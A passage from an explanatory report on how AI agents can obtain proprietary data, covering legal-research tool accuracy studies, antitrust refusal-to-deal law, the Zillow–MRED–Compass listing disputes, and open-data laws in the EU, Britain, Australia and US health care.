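| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Thomson Reuters | 33% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 43% |

Access to a legal database helped, but it did not guarantee good answers. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%, though both companies have long-established citators and large editorial staffs. Practical Law's tool had a low hallucination rate, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. Thomson Reuters replied that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate when the company tested it on the kinds of questions its customers ask.

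In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published an evaluation of legal research that scored accuracy separately from the quality of the authorities cited. Vals AI gave about 200 questions to three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers answered the same questions for comparison.

ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, about the same as the specialist products, and the lawyers scored 71%. The specialist products averaged 76% for the quality of their cited sources, and ChatGPT scored 70%. All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, ahead of the lawyers' 69%. These results show that companies without editorial material from Westlaw or LexisNexis could match or beat lawyers on these questions. Neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis took part, so we can't tell from the evaluation whether their agents would have done better.

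The six-point gap in source quality matters in practice because a lawyer filing a brief needs a binding decision from the right court, not just a correct statement of law supported by a blog post. A home buyer deciding whether to worry about a clause can often manage with the blog post.

*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues, also suggests that a database mainly helps with sources. Law students completed legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or with Vincent AI, a tool built on vLex's database rather than Westlaw or LexisNexis. Both AI tools made the students much more productive. Work done with Vincent contained about as much invented material as work done without AI, while work done with o1-preview contained more.

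None of these studies isolates the value of headnotes or citators, because the products also differed in their models, search methods and instructions. A better test would give one model the same questions three times, first with court opinions alone, then with headnotes added and finally with a citator. The publishers could easily run this test, but outsiders would need permission to use the publishers' material.

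Until someone runs such a test, the citator looks like the hardest layer to do without. An AI model can summarize an opinion once it has the text. To tell whether the opinion is still good law, it has to find every later decision that cites the opinion, work out whether each one followed, distinguished or rejected it, and check whether the later court had the power to overrule it. It also has to detect when a new statute or a decision on a related point has undermined the opinion without mentioning it.

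A citator's small error rate adds up when a memo relies on many cases. Suppose a citator labels 98% of cases correctly and its errors are independent. If a memo relies on ten cases, the chance that all ten labels are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. With 99.8% accuracy, that chance rises to about 98%. Filevine's claim to match the leading citators would be much easier to judge if an independent tester published error rates for Filevine's citator and the leading ones on the same set of overruled cases.

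## When does antitrust law make an owner share its data?

Antitrust law seldom makes a company share its database with a competitor, so an owner can foreclose a rival in the economists' sense without breaking the law. In the United States, an excluded rival is most likely to win when competitors control the data together, and unlikely to win when a single owner has never supplied it. European law helps the rival more, especially since a 2025 judgment about Google's software for cars. Ross's counterclaims against Thomson Reuters failed before any court decided whether Thomson Reuters had to license Westlaw. A dispute over Chicago's home listings came closer to that question in 2026, but the judge sent the case to arbitration.

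### One owner acting alone

The main US antitrust statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 prohibits monopolizing a market by improper means, even if a firm acts alone. Being a monopolist is legal, and a monopolist may usually choose its customers, so a rival's claim against one firm for refusing to deal must fit a narrow exception.

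The exception comes from a dispute over ski tickets. One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint pass. Then the larger company said it would continue only if Highlands accepted a fixed 12.5% of the revenue, less than it had been getting. Highlands refused, and the pass ended. Highlands tried to put together its own four-mountain package, but the larger company would not sell it lift tickets even at full retail price.

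In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict for Highlands against its larger rival. The larger company had given up revenue and annoyed its own customers without a convincing business reason, so the jury could conclude that it was accepting a loss to weaken Highlands.

The Court kept this exception narrow in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A telecommunications statute required Verizon to open its local network to competing phone companies. A New York law firm that was a customer of one competitor claimed that Verizon had handled competitors' orders badly to keep customers for itself. The Court held that this did not violate the Sherman Act, and described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so it had not ended a profitable arrangement, which might have suggested an anticompetitive motive. It also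 did not sell the public access to the parts of its network that competitors used, while the ski company had refused to sell Highlands tickets that anyone else could buy.

The Court in *Trinko* was also wary of forced sharing in general because it can discourage investment, judges are poorly placed to set prices and terms of supply, and competitors who have to negotiate with each other may start to collude. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Court added that a firm with no antitrust duty to supply a rival has no duty to offer it a price that leaves room for profit. A high fee for data is therefore hard to challenge on its own.

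Lower courts differ on when a refusal to deal can still violate antitrust law. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), the federal appeals court in Denver required a past arrangement that was voluntary and presumably profitable, and a decision to end it that made sense only because it would harm competition. The Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, was more receptive in *Viamedia v. Comcast* (2020), letting an advertising company pursue its claim against Comcast for cutting it off from the exchanges through which cable companies sell regional advertising.

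Most makers of AI agents would have trouble with either version, because the owner has never supplied them with data. A listing service that ends a feed it has sold to a home-search company for ten years takes a bigger legal risk than one that turns away a newcomer. An owner therefore has a reason to refuse the first AI company that asks.

### Essential facilities

Some lower courts have ordered access to an "essential facility", an input that rivals need and cannot reproduce. The best-known test comes from a 1983 case about AT&T's telephone network. The rival must show that a monopolist controls the facility, that the rival cannot reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist has denied access, and that granting access is feasible.

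The Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that it had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine, and it declined to adopt or reject it. Plaintiffs still bring claims under the doctrine, but they rarely succeed. Critics object that it punishes a firm for building something valuable. Defenders reply that some facilities owe their value to history or to the number of people who use them, neither of which a competitor can copy.

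The feasibility part of the test is easier to meet for a database than for a bridge or a railway station, because one more user of a data feed does not crowd out the others. The duplication part is harder to assess. Under *Feist*, anyone may collect a home's address and price from another source, so a listing service can argue that rivals could duplicate its data. A credit bureau's files would be much harder to duplicate, because thousands of lenders supply them privately.

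### Owners who act together

Courts treat competitors more strictly when they agree to exclude someone, because the agreement replaces decisions each would otherwise make independently. *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) applied this to an information business. The Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers, which shared their news and could not sell it to outsiders. Its bylaws let applicants join fairly easily, but one that competed with an existing member had to win a majority vote and make a large payment unless that member waived its objection.

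The Supreme Court held that these bylaws violated the Sherman Act, even though other news agencies existed and newspapers could publish without the Associated Press. It did not require proof that the Associated Press's news was indispensable. Under the modest remedy, the Associated Press could still choose its members but could no longer hold an applicant's competition with a member against the applicant. The judges did not have to set a price or write a contract, because the cooperative already had terms for its members.

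An agreement between competitors is not automatically illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court said that courts should usually examine fully the effects of a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member before condemning it, unless the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something rivals need. A database run by competitors also needs some rules, because otherwise members could take everyone's records and contribute none.

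Competing brokers often control a listing service, so its rules can count as agreements among competitors. In *United States v. Realty Multi-List* (1980), a federal appeals court held that if brokers need a listing service to compete, the service must justify its entry rules and keep them no broader than necessary. In *Realcomp v. FTC* (2011), an appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that a Michigan listing service unreasonably restrained competition by withholding certain discount brokers' listings from the feed it sent to public websites.

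These cases protected brokers. An AI developer that is not a broker would have to show that its exclusion harms competition for home buyers or sellers, not just its own business. It would also have to prove an agreement. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled against REX, a discount brokerage whose listings Zillow had moved to a separate tab under one of NAR's rules. Listing services could choose whether to adopt the rule, which undermined REX's claim that NAR had joined an agreement. NAR also lets each listing service assess AI apps for itself, which makes a nationwide conspiracy claim harder for the same reason.

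### The European test

EU law prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, and EU courts have developed a separate test for refusals to supply. In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters in Ireland and Britain each published a weekly guide to their own programs and used copyright to stop a publisher from combining their schedules in a single guide. The Court of Justice found this abusive because the schedules were indispensable for a new product that viewers wanted and the broadcasters did not offer, the broadcasters had no justification for refusing to share them, and the refusal kept all competition out of the market for weekly guides.

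*Bronner* (1998) shows how hard it is to prove that access is "indispensable". The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The Court pointed out that the publisher could sell papers by post, in shops and at kiosks. The publisher also had to show that a second delivery network would be uneconomic even for a paper with a circulation comparable to its competitor's, not just for one with a small circulation.

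*IMS Health* (2004) applied similar conditions to a copyrighted way of organizing data. IMS divided Germany into 1,860 areas to report drug sales, and drug companies had built systems around these areas. A competitor wanted to use the same structure. The Court held that IMS would have to license it only if the competitor intended to offer a new product for which there was potential demand, the refusal had no objective justification, and the refusal would exclude all competition in the market for the reports. Whether the structure was indispensable depended partly on the drug companies' role in designing it and what it would cost them to switch to another.

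An agent that searches listings in natural language, compares financing and checks a purchase contract might count as a new product under *Magill*, but one that only adds a chat box to the same listings shown on the owner's website is less likely to.

#### What changed in 2025

In the Android Auto case, the energy company Enel X had an app for finding and booking electric-car chargers, and it asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €100 million in 2021. Google argued that drivers could use the app on their phones, so Android Auto was not indispensable.

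On February 25, 2025, the Court of Justice held that the *Bronner* requirement of indispensability does not apply if a dominant company developed its platform so that other companies could use it too. In that case, it can be enough that access would make the rival's product more attractive to consumers. A refusal that can harm competition may be abusive even if the rival has stayed in business.

Google had also said that it had no software template for charging apps. The Court held that a company may refuse access that would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must develop the software needed for access within a reasonable time and may charge an appropriate fee. A database owner could therefore refuse a careless agent on security grounds, but not merely because it had not built a connector for agents.

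The judgment's effect on data is less certain. A listing database that already feeds dozens of websites looks like a platform built for others, while a lender's internal customer records do not. Many European databases also have copyright or database-right protection, and the Court did not say that *Android Auto* replaces the new-product condition of *Magill* and *IMS Health* for protected material.

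| Situation | What the rival generally has to show | A listing owner's likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| US, one owner | Monopoly power, and usually that the owner ended a profitable arrangement in order to weaken competition | It never supplied the rival |
| US, essential facility | A monopolist denies access to something the rival cannot duplicate and the owner could feasibly share | The rival can get listings from brokers |
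| US, competitors acting together | An agreement that unreasonably harms competition | There was no agreement, or the rule keeps the database complete |
| EU, system built for the owner's own use | Dominance, no realistic substitute, the elimination of competition and no justification; for protected material, also a new product | Other sources exist |
| EU, system built for others too | Dominance, and a refusal that can harm competition by denying access that would make the rival's product more attractive | Access would be insecure or technically impossible |

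### Zillow's ban and the Compass suit

The Chicago dispute began in April 2025, when Zillow announced that it would not show homes that brokers had first marketed only to selected buyers, for example behind a registration wall. The policy threatened the strategy of Compass, the largest US residential brokerage, which often offers a home privately before listing it publicly.

Compass sued Zillow in federal court in New York that June. Zillow (2025) argued that it had "No Duty to Deal" with Compass. In February 2026 Judge Jeannette Vargas refused to suspend the policy while the case continued. She held that Compass had not provided enough evidence that Zillow had monopoly power in online home search, according to National Mortgage News' *Compass loses bid to temporarily block Zillow listing rules*. A legal summary on Mondaq adds that the removed homes made up only 0.06% of the brokerages' new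 listings on Zillow, and that Zillow's market share did not discourage buyers from using other sites.

Compass also claimed that Zillow had conspired with competitors. Garza's *Judge Denies Compass’s Bid to Block Zillow Rules* (2026) reports that Vargas did not find this credible. Compass withdrew the suit on March 18, according to Bloomberg Law's *Compass Drops Lawsuit Over Zillow’s Home-Listing Rules* (2026). The ruling was preliminary, so no court finally decided whether Zillow's policy was lawful.

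### Zillow v. MRED and Compass

Zillow then enforced its policy nearly everywhere except Chicago. The listing service there, Midwest Real Estate Data (MRED), bars websites that use its feed from filtering out homes by brokerage or agent. In the fall of 2025 Compass's chief executive, Robert Reffkin, had asked several listing services to end Zillow's feeds, according to a court filing described in Real Estate News' *Judge grants Zillow’s request to reinstate MRED listing feeds* (2026). MRED's chief executive, Rebecca Jensen, threatened to suspend Zillow's feed, and Zillow delayed enforcement in the region.

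On April 24, 2026, MRED opened its database to brokers nationwide, with Compass as its first partner. MRED could now hold Compass listings from places where Zillow was enforcing its ban. Jensen warned Zillow that it would lose the feed if it did not display those listings. Real Estate News reported that there were nine such homes, all outside Illinois.

Zillow sued MRED and Compass on May 12, claiming that MRED had a monopoly on Chicago-area listings and had joined Compass in a group boycott to make Zillow change its policy. On May 18, Zillow asked the court to prevent MRED from cutting off its listing feed and called the cut-off an attempt to "kneecap" it as a competitor, according to Real Estate News' *Zillow asks court to preempt MRED listing feed termination* (2026). Zillow also sent Chicago brokers instructions for sending it their listings directly.

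MRED cut the feed on May 20, which removed Zillow's access to about 43,000 listings, according to The Real Deal's *Judge orders Chicago MLS to restore Zillow access to listings* (2026). MRED said Zillow was giving up 99.98% of the listings because it disliked how brokers had marketed the other 0.02%. The 0.02% matches the nine disputed homes, but the percentages don't measure what either side had at stake, because both expected the outcome to affect private listings in other regions.

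#### The temporary order

On May 22, Judge John Tharp of the federal court in Chicago ordered MRED to restore the feed. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Reclaims Listing Data After Chicago Group Cuts Access* (2026) reports that the order initially lasted 14 days. In return, Zillow had to display the nine homes and could not apply its ban in any ZIP code with an MRED listing in the past year. By Zillow's count, only 12 of those ZIP codes were outside MRED's traditional territory. Tharp denied Zillow's request for an order against Compass.

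All three companies claimed victory. The order kept the homes on Zillow, but did so by making Zillow temporarily accept most of MRED's demands.

In June Tharp extended the order. He also refused to make MRED and Compass hand over certain communications, calling Zillow's request "unduly burdensome", according to Real Estate News' *Judge denies Zillow’s request for MRED-Compass calls, emails* (2026). The refusal mattered because the case depended on whether MRED and Compass had acted together, and their private messages were an obvious place to look for evidence.

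#### The July hearing

Just before the hearing on a longer-lasting injunction, MRED asked Tharp to send the dispute to arbitration (Han, 2026, *MRED seeks arbitration in Zillow antitrust lawsuit*). Zillow replied that it had never agreed to arbitrate (Garza, 2026, *COURT REPORT*).

Witnesses testified on July 1 and 2. Errol Samuelson of Zillow said that Compass's approach kept homes "behind a velvet rope". Jensen compared herself to an umpire and said that Zillow had broken rules against selective filtering. Reffkin accused Zillow of offering Compass up to $1.6 billion in extra revenue to stop marketing homes elsewhere (Lounsberry, 2026, *What we learned from Zillow’s courtroom clash with Chicago MLS and Compass*). Reffkin and Jensen denied a conspiracy and testified that Zillow executives had threatened them (Garza, 2026).

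Each side also accused the other of changing its standards to suit itself. Compass said that Zillow had adjusted its policy to launch its own product, Preview, and Zillow said that MRED had changed its rules so that it could cut the feed (Aufenkamp, 2026, *2 days in Chicago that could change real estate everywhere*). Both accusations bear on justification, because the claim that a rule is neutral is less convincing if the company that wrote the rule changed it during the dispute.

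#### The September ruling

In September 2026 Tharp dissolved the temporary order and sent Zillow and MRED to arbitration over their listings contract. Claims Journal's *Zillow Loses Antitrust Battle Over Chicago Area Listing Feed* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence of an illegal boycott. He accepted that losing the feed would harm Zillow, but only "if it attempts to enforce its listing standards", since Zillow could keep the feed by displaying the homes. MRED had likewise called the harm "entirely self-inflicted", according to Real Estate News (2026).

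It makes sense for a court to consider whether a company could have avoided the harm when deciding on a preliminary injunction. Courts grant these injunctions to prevent harm they could not repair later, and a company that can protect itself until the trial needs one less. Showing nine more homes would have taken Zillow little money or computing.

If courts used the argument to decide whether a boycott is legal, they would allow most boycotts, because most end once the target gives in. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress manufacturers refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the arrangement illegal even though a shop could avoid the boycott by agreeing not to sell copies. Likewise, if MRED and Compass had made an otherwise unlawful agreement to impose the condition on Zillow, Zillow's ability to accept it would not make the agreement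 lawful.

Tharp's ruling did not finally decide whether such an agreement existed. It also left open whether MRED's filtering rule is lawful, whether Zillow broke its contract, and whether a listing service with a regional monopoly ever has to supply listings to a portal. Zillow said it would continue the case in arbitration, where hearings and decisions are often private. No later ruling on the antitrust claims appears to have been published.

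If an AI agent loses its listing feed because it hides some brokers' homes, its maker can avoid the harm by showing them, as Zillow could. But a court could not call the harm avoidable if the listing service refused the agent because it is an AI agent, since its maker would have no condition to meet.

### Six listing services sue Compass

Many listing services require a broker who markets a home publicly to put it in the shared database as well, which makes the database complete. In October 2026 the conflict spread to these rules. Compass sued California Regional MLS (CRMLS), claiming that its rules violate antitrust law, and CRMLS sued to have them declared lawful.

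On October 21 six more listing services sued Compass in federal court in New York: Arizona Regional MLS, REcolorado, Canopy MLS, Hive MLS, Doorify MLS and Bridge MLS. They want the court to declare that their rules comply with state and federal antitrust law, and to stop Compass from suing them. They argue that the database would lose its value if brokers could search everyone else's listings for their buyers while withholding their own (Williams, 2026, *Six MLSs Sue Compass, Seeking to Block Lawsuits and Affirm Rules*). Compass answers that only the law and the homeowner should decide how an agent markets a home, and that listing services with more than 350,000 agents in 12 states already allow the kind of marketing it wants.

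Preventing free-riding is a better justification for these rules than for many refusals to share, because the rules add homes to the database. But requiring brokerages to contribute their listings can also protect listing services from a brokerage that might build a competing one. A court would have to ask whether a narrower rule, such as one with a short grace period for private marketing, would keep the database nearly as complete.

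The outcome would affect AI agents, though none is a party to the case. If Compass wins, a licensed feed could contain fewer homes, and an AI agent would need separate deals with large brokerages. Compass has also asked listing services not to give its data to recruiting or technology firms. A brokerage that controls both its private listings and the reuse of its public ones could have more influence over AI agents than a listing service does.

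### Two cases that opened real estate data

In 2005 the US Justice Department sued NAR over rules for "virtual office websites". These are password-protected sites where a broker's registered customers can search the listing service, much as they could in the broker's office. NAR's policy let traditional brokers keep their listings off these sites. A broker who served customers online could therefore show them fewer homes than a competitor who used printouts.

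NAR settled in 2008 without a trial. It had to replace the policy with one that did not discriminate against brokers who used such websites, and the court's order lasted ten years. Brokers could no longer withhold their listings from online competitors, although an individual seller could still keep a home off the internet. The settlement opened the data only to brokers who belonged to a listing service and gave technology companies no right to a feed.

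The Canadian case went through a full hearing. The Toronto Real Estate Board, the country's largest, let its members operate similar websites but left some records out of the data feed for those sites, including the prices of sold homes, details of expired or withdrawn listings, and the commissions offered to buyers' brokers. Members could still give customers the same information in person, by email or by fax.

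The Commissioner of Competition challenged the restrictions in 2011 as an abuse of dominance. The Competition Tribunal first dismissed the case because the board did not compete with its members. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that the law could still apply to the board, and in 2016 the Tribunal decided against it. The Tribunal found that the restrictions had substantially prevented competition, mainly by limiting innovation and the range and quality of brokerage services.

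The board said it was protecting the privacy of buyers and sellers. The Tribunal found little evidence that privacy had motivated the restrictions when the board adopted them, and members were already sharing the same records by other means. The board's copyright defense also failed, partly because the board had not used enough skill and judgment in compiling its database for copyright to apply. The Tribunal ordered the board to include the disputed records in the feed and to let members use them on their websites. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2017, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case in 2018.

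For both remedies, the authorities compared online brokers with other members and ordered similar access. This avoided the problem that worried the US Supreme Court in *Trinko*, because they did not have to design a new service or work out a fair price from scratch. The same comparison could apply to an AI agent operated by a member broker. If a broker may email a customer the sale prices of ten nearby homes, a rule that forbids the broker's AI agent to show them needs a reason specific to the agent.

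### Contracts and technical barriers

A rival can sometimes avoid the strict refusal-to-deal test by challenging how an owner stops others from giving the rival data. *CoStar v. CREXi* is an example. CoStar, which runs the commercial property listing site LoopNet, sued its smaller competitor CREXi in 2020 for copying photographs, and CREXi responded with antitrust claims. It said CoStar's contracts prevented brokers from giving their own listings to competitors. It also said CoStar, which supplied the search tool on many brokers' websites, had used technical measures to block CREXi from those sites even when the brokers wanted to let it in.

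The trial court rejected the antitrust claims, but the Ninth Circuit revived most of them in June 2025. It reasoned that CREXi was asking CoStar to stop interfering with brokers who were willing to deal with CREXi, not to share CoStar's own database. That is closer to an exclusive-dealing claim. The court considered only whether CREXi's allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

The distinction could help an AI developer. Suppose a listing service refuses to provide a feed, and the developer persuades 200 brokers to send their listings directly. If the service then threatens to expel those brokers, the developer can challenge the threat without claiming a right to the database. A technical block on the brokers' own websites would raise the same issue.

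Car dealers keep sales and repair records in software from companies such as CDK and Reynolds. Authenticom used logins that dealers shared with it to extract the records and pass them to other companies' apps. CDK and Reynolds, which sold competing data services, blocked Authenticom. In *Authenticom v. CDK*, it alleged that the two had agreed to close their systems to outsiders. In 2017 a trial judge in Wisconsin ordered both to give Authenticom access while the case continued.

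The Seventh Circuit overturned that order within months. If the companies had made an illegal agreement, the judge could suspend it. But the order also made each company deal with Authenticom on terms the judge had set, although either might have been free to refuse on its own. CDK later agreed to pay $630 million to settle related claims by software vendors. The difference between a court order for access and damages is important for a new company, because damages may arrive years after it has run out of money.

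Courts sometimes order a company to share data as a remedy for another antitrust violation. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search index and data about users' searches with qualified competitors, after finding that it had illegally protected its search monopoly through exclusive distribution deals. The order is a remedy for those deals, so it does not establish that search engines have a general duty to share data. Google appealed in January 2026.

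### If a listing service refuses a home-buying agent

Suppose a startup offers home buyers an independent AI agent. The startup asks a US listing service that covers 10,000 homes for a data feed, accepts the standard fee and promises to show every home. The listing service refuses.

The startup should first find out who decided to refuse it access. If a board of competing brokers voted to keep out agents that might reduce commissions, the startup can argue under *Associated Press* that competitors acted together. If the staff applied a policy that no broker influenced, the refusal looks more like one firm's decision. Even when a private outside company owns the listing service, as one has owned REcolorado since 2024, brokers could still agree with the owner to exclude someone. But suspicious contacts between a broker and a listing service may not be enough to prove an agreement, as Zillow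 found.

If the startup cannot show joint action, its history with the listing service matters. The startup has never had a feed, so *Aspen Skiing* helps it little. Its case would be stronger if the service had supplied it profitably for three years, then cut it off in the month the service launched its own agent. The startup could also point out that the service sells the same feed to other technology companies on standard terms, as the ski company sold tickets to everyone except Highlands, but that comparison alone would probably not be enough.

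The startup then has to show that it has no good substitute. If the 40 largest brokerages hold 60% of the listings, signing all 40 would still leave out 4,000 homes. Hundreds of small brokerages hold the rest, and each would need its own agreement. The listing service could answer that a portal's app already supplies those homes, but an app that returns only previews would be a poor substitute.

The listing service might justify its refusal by saying that only brokers may use its data, that AI agents misstate listings, or that sellers have not consented. The startup can test the accuracy argument by offering to display each record unchanged and to accept an audit. The broker requirement is harder to overcome, because the 2008 settlement and the other listing cases protected brokers. The startup could meet it by becoming a brokerage or by operating its agent for a brokerage that already belongs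 to the service.

Finally, the startup should ask for something a court can supervise, such as the same license the owner gives other members' suppliers. If it asked the owner to build a connector and charge a fair price per query, the judge would have to design a product and regulate its price. A quick order is unlikely in any case; the Toronto dispute took seven years.

The startup would therefore have its strongest US case if it held a brokerage license, challenged a rule that competing brokers adopted together, and asked for the same access as other members. Without these, it may do better to collect listings directly from brokers and sue only if someone stops the brokers from cooperating.

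In the EU, the startup would have to prove that the owner is dominant. A network such as Orpi, which has many competitors, probably is not, but a leading portal might be. If that portal already ran a connector for one AI assistant, the startup could cite the connector as evidence that the portal had built its system for outside companies. Under *Android Auto*, the startup would then not have to prove that the listings were indispensable, but it would still have to show that the portal's refusal to share them could harm competition. The portal could respond that the connector was a limited service for a chosen partner, or that the startup's agent was unsafe.

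## Which other laws open industry data, and do they cover agents?

Some laws and court orders require data holders to share their records, so each newcomer doesn't have to win an antitrust case. Europe, Britain, Australia and the US health system have such open-data rules. The company behind an AI agent can qualify under most of them, but the agent itself can't, because the rules give access to people and companies. Nearly all of these rules open one customer's records at a time, so they can open a home buyer's bank records but not the list of homes for sale.

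The rules differ on who may request data, which data they cover and what the holder may charge. They also differ on whether the recipient may act or only read, and on who approves recipients.

### Payment accounts in the EU

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which took effect in 2018, a bank must give a licensed company access to a customer's online payment accounts if the customer agrees. An account information service can read balances and transactions, and a payment initiation service can tell the bank to send money. Neither needs a contract with the bank, so the bank can't use one to demand fees like those JPMorgan sought from Plaid. The bank can refuse a company only for objective reasons related to fraud or unauthorized access, and must report the refusal to its regulator.

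The developer of an AI agent can get a license from a national regulator or work through an aggregator that has one. A payment initiation firm needs at least €50,000 in initial capital and liability insurance, so a small developer will probably use an aggregator.

The customer normally has to confirm an online payment with two independent proofs, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the approval covers only that amount and payee. This gives the customer a chance to catch an agent's mistake before any money moves. An agent that pays bills when the customer isn't there to approve them has to rely on exemptions, such as the one for payees the customer has already marked as trusted.

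In November 2025, the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a replacement for PSD2. It keeps the right of access and adds a dashboard where customers can see and cancel the permissions they have given. PSD2 will apply until the new rules take effect, after a long transition.

#### The proposal for other financial data

PSD2 does not cover mortgages, most savings and investments, or insurance. In June 2023, the European Commission proposed a Financial Data Access regulation that would open data on these products too. Customers could send the data to authorized firms, which could read it but not act on it. Unlike under PSD2, companies holding the data could charge reasonable fees, and they and the recipients would have to join schemes that set the fees and technical standards.

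The regulation would let a buyer's agent see the terms of an existing mortgage, which US banks would not have to share even under the 2024 rule on financial data. It would not open credit bureaus' files. Parliament and the member states began negotiating the final text in the spring of 2025 and had not agreed by the end of that year. One dispute was whether to bar the largest technology companies from receiving the data.

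### The Data Act and its ban on gatekeepers

The EU's Data Act already excludes those companies. Since September 2025 it has given users of connected products, such as cars and heat pumps, a right to the data the products generate. A homeowner could ask a heat pump's manufacturer to send the pump's readings to an AI agent that estimates heating costs. Someone buying the home would need the seller to make the request, because the right belongs to the product's user.

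The user pays nothing. The manufacturer can charge the recipient reasonable compensation, but no more than its costs if the recipient is a small company. The recipient needs no license but may not use the data to develop a competing product. The Act also prevents manufacturers from using the EU database right to block access to this data.

Companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act can't be recipients. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. They also can't accept data that users have obtained under the Data Act, so a homeowner who downloads the heat pump's readings this way can't hand them to Google's Gemini. A gatekeeper can still negotiate a voluntary contract with the manufacturer.

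A small developer therefore has better access than Google. The reverse is true in the US listings market, where OpenAI's size helped it attract partners. The ban stops the largest platforms from using the Act to add household data to what they already hold, but it also overrides the choice of a user who trusts Gemini and wants its advice.

### The Digital Markets Act's data duties

The Digital Markets Act also requires gatekeepers to send data from a user's activity on their main services to a company the user authorizes, continuously and for free. An agent's maker could use this right to read a customer's Amazon order history but not to place an order, so the right would not settle a dispute like the one between Amazon and Perplexity.

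A different duty, covering pooled data, requires Google to give other search engines access to data on rankings, queries, clicks and views on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google must first anonymize the personal data. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google should do this, including whether makers of AI chatbots are eligible for the data. Parallel proceedings concerned rival AI services' access to the Android features that Gemini uses.

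Google has since challenged the resulting decisions, objecting that they would force it to share private search history "without sufficient anonymization" and weaken Android's security (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). An appeal to the EU courts does not by itself suspend a Commission decision.

Google's privacy objection has some merit, because a rare query can identify the person who typed it. Someone who searches for their own address and then for a bankruptcy lawyer has revealed a lot, even if Google removes the account name. Removing all rare queries would protect such people but would also remove the data that a small search engine finds hardest to collect.

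The duty to share search data applies only to recipients that provide an online search engine. An assistant that searches the whole web could plausibly qualify, but a home-buying agent that queries listing services could not.

### Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act

Britain kept the EU's payment rules when it left, so licensed firms there can already read accounts and start payments. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, lets ministers set up similar "smart data" schemes in other industries.

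The Act leaves most of the five questions to ministers. Their regulations can name the data holders, set or limit fees, and decide who approves recipients. They can also let an approved company act for the customer, for example by switching an energy contract. An AI agent's maker could qualify as one of these companies. But the Act gives nobody a right to an industry's data until ministers write the regulations for that industry. Open banking appears to be the only scheme operating on a large scale, and it still rests on the older payment rules.

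The Act covers customer data and also "business data", which includes information about what a company sells, such as prices, terms and customer reviews. Ministers can require a company to publish business data or supply it to others, even if no customer has asked.

### Australia's Consumer Data Right

Under Australia's Consumer Data Right, a business that holds a customer's data sends it for free, with the customer's consent, to a company accredited by the country's competition regulator. Consent usually lasts for up to a year. The law began with banks in 2020 and expanded to energy in 2022. The government then extended it to non-bank lenders, with the first customer data due in November 2026.

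The maker of an AI agent can apply for accreditation or act as the representative of an accredited company. A customer can also send the data to a mortgage broker or another trusted adviser, who does not need accreditation. A small developer might therefore get access to the data by supplying its agent to brokers, though a broker would have to be involved in every case.

Banks must also publish their interest rates, fees and eligibility conditions in a standard format that anyone's software can read. An agent can compare mortgages from dozens of banks without accreditation or a customer's consent. A particular customer may not get the advertised rate, so the agent still needs that customer's records for a reliable estimate.

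In 2024 Australia's parliament added "action initiation" to the Consumer Data Right. An accredited company could pass on a customer's instruction to make a payment or close an account, and the provider would have to treat it like an instruction directly from the customer. This comes closer than any other rule in this section to a general right to use an agent. But a minister must first declare which actions the right covers, and the government had declared none by the end of 2025, so for now an agent can use the right only to read data.

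### US health records

The closest US equivalent to a working open-data rule is in health care. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits "information blocking", or practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information. The ban applies to health care providers, networks that exchange records, and companies that make certified records software. Software makers and networks face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

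The rules have exceptions for privacy, security and technical infeasibility, among others. A holder can charge many recipients a fee that includes a reasonable profit, but it can't charge patients for electronic access to their own records. Certified software must include a connection that lets an app the patient chooses read the record. The app's maker needs no license but registers with the software company, which has little power to reject an app the patient wants.

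A patient's AI agent can use this connection like any other app. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed stating explicitly that "access" covers automated means, including autonomous AI systems. If adopted in that form, the change would make it harder for a data holder to refuse an agent just because it is software, though the agent could still only read the data.

*Real Time Medical Systems v. PointClickCare* (2025) shows how the ban on information blocking can protect automated access. Real Time analyzed nursing home records, which its bots collected through accounts the nursing homes had provided. PointClickCare, which made the records system and was developing a competing product, began blocking those accounts with unsolvable puzzles. It said the bots slowed its system and threatened security. The federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, upheld a preliminary order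 against the blocking because PointClickCare had probably not met the conditions of any exception to the ban. Private companies can't sue under the information-blocking rules, so Real Time relied on Maryland's unfair competition law.

#### Particle Health v. Epic

Checking who requests health records is also a legitimate way to protect them. Particle Health and Epic Systems are in a dispute over whether Epic used such checks to damage a competitor. Epic makes the most widely used US software for health records and also sells insurers a product for retrieving records in bulk. Particle retrieves records for other companies, including some that both insure and treat patients.

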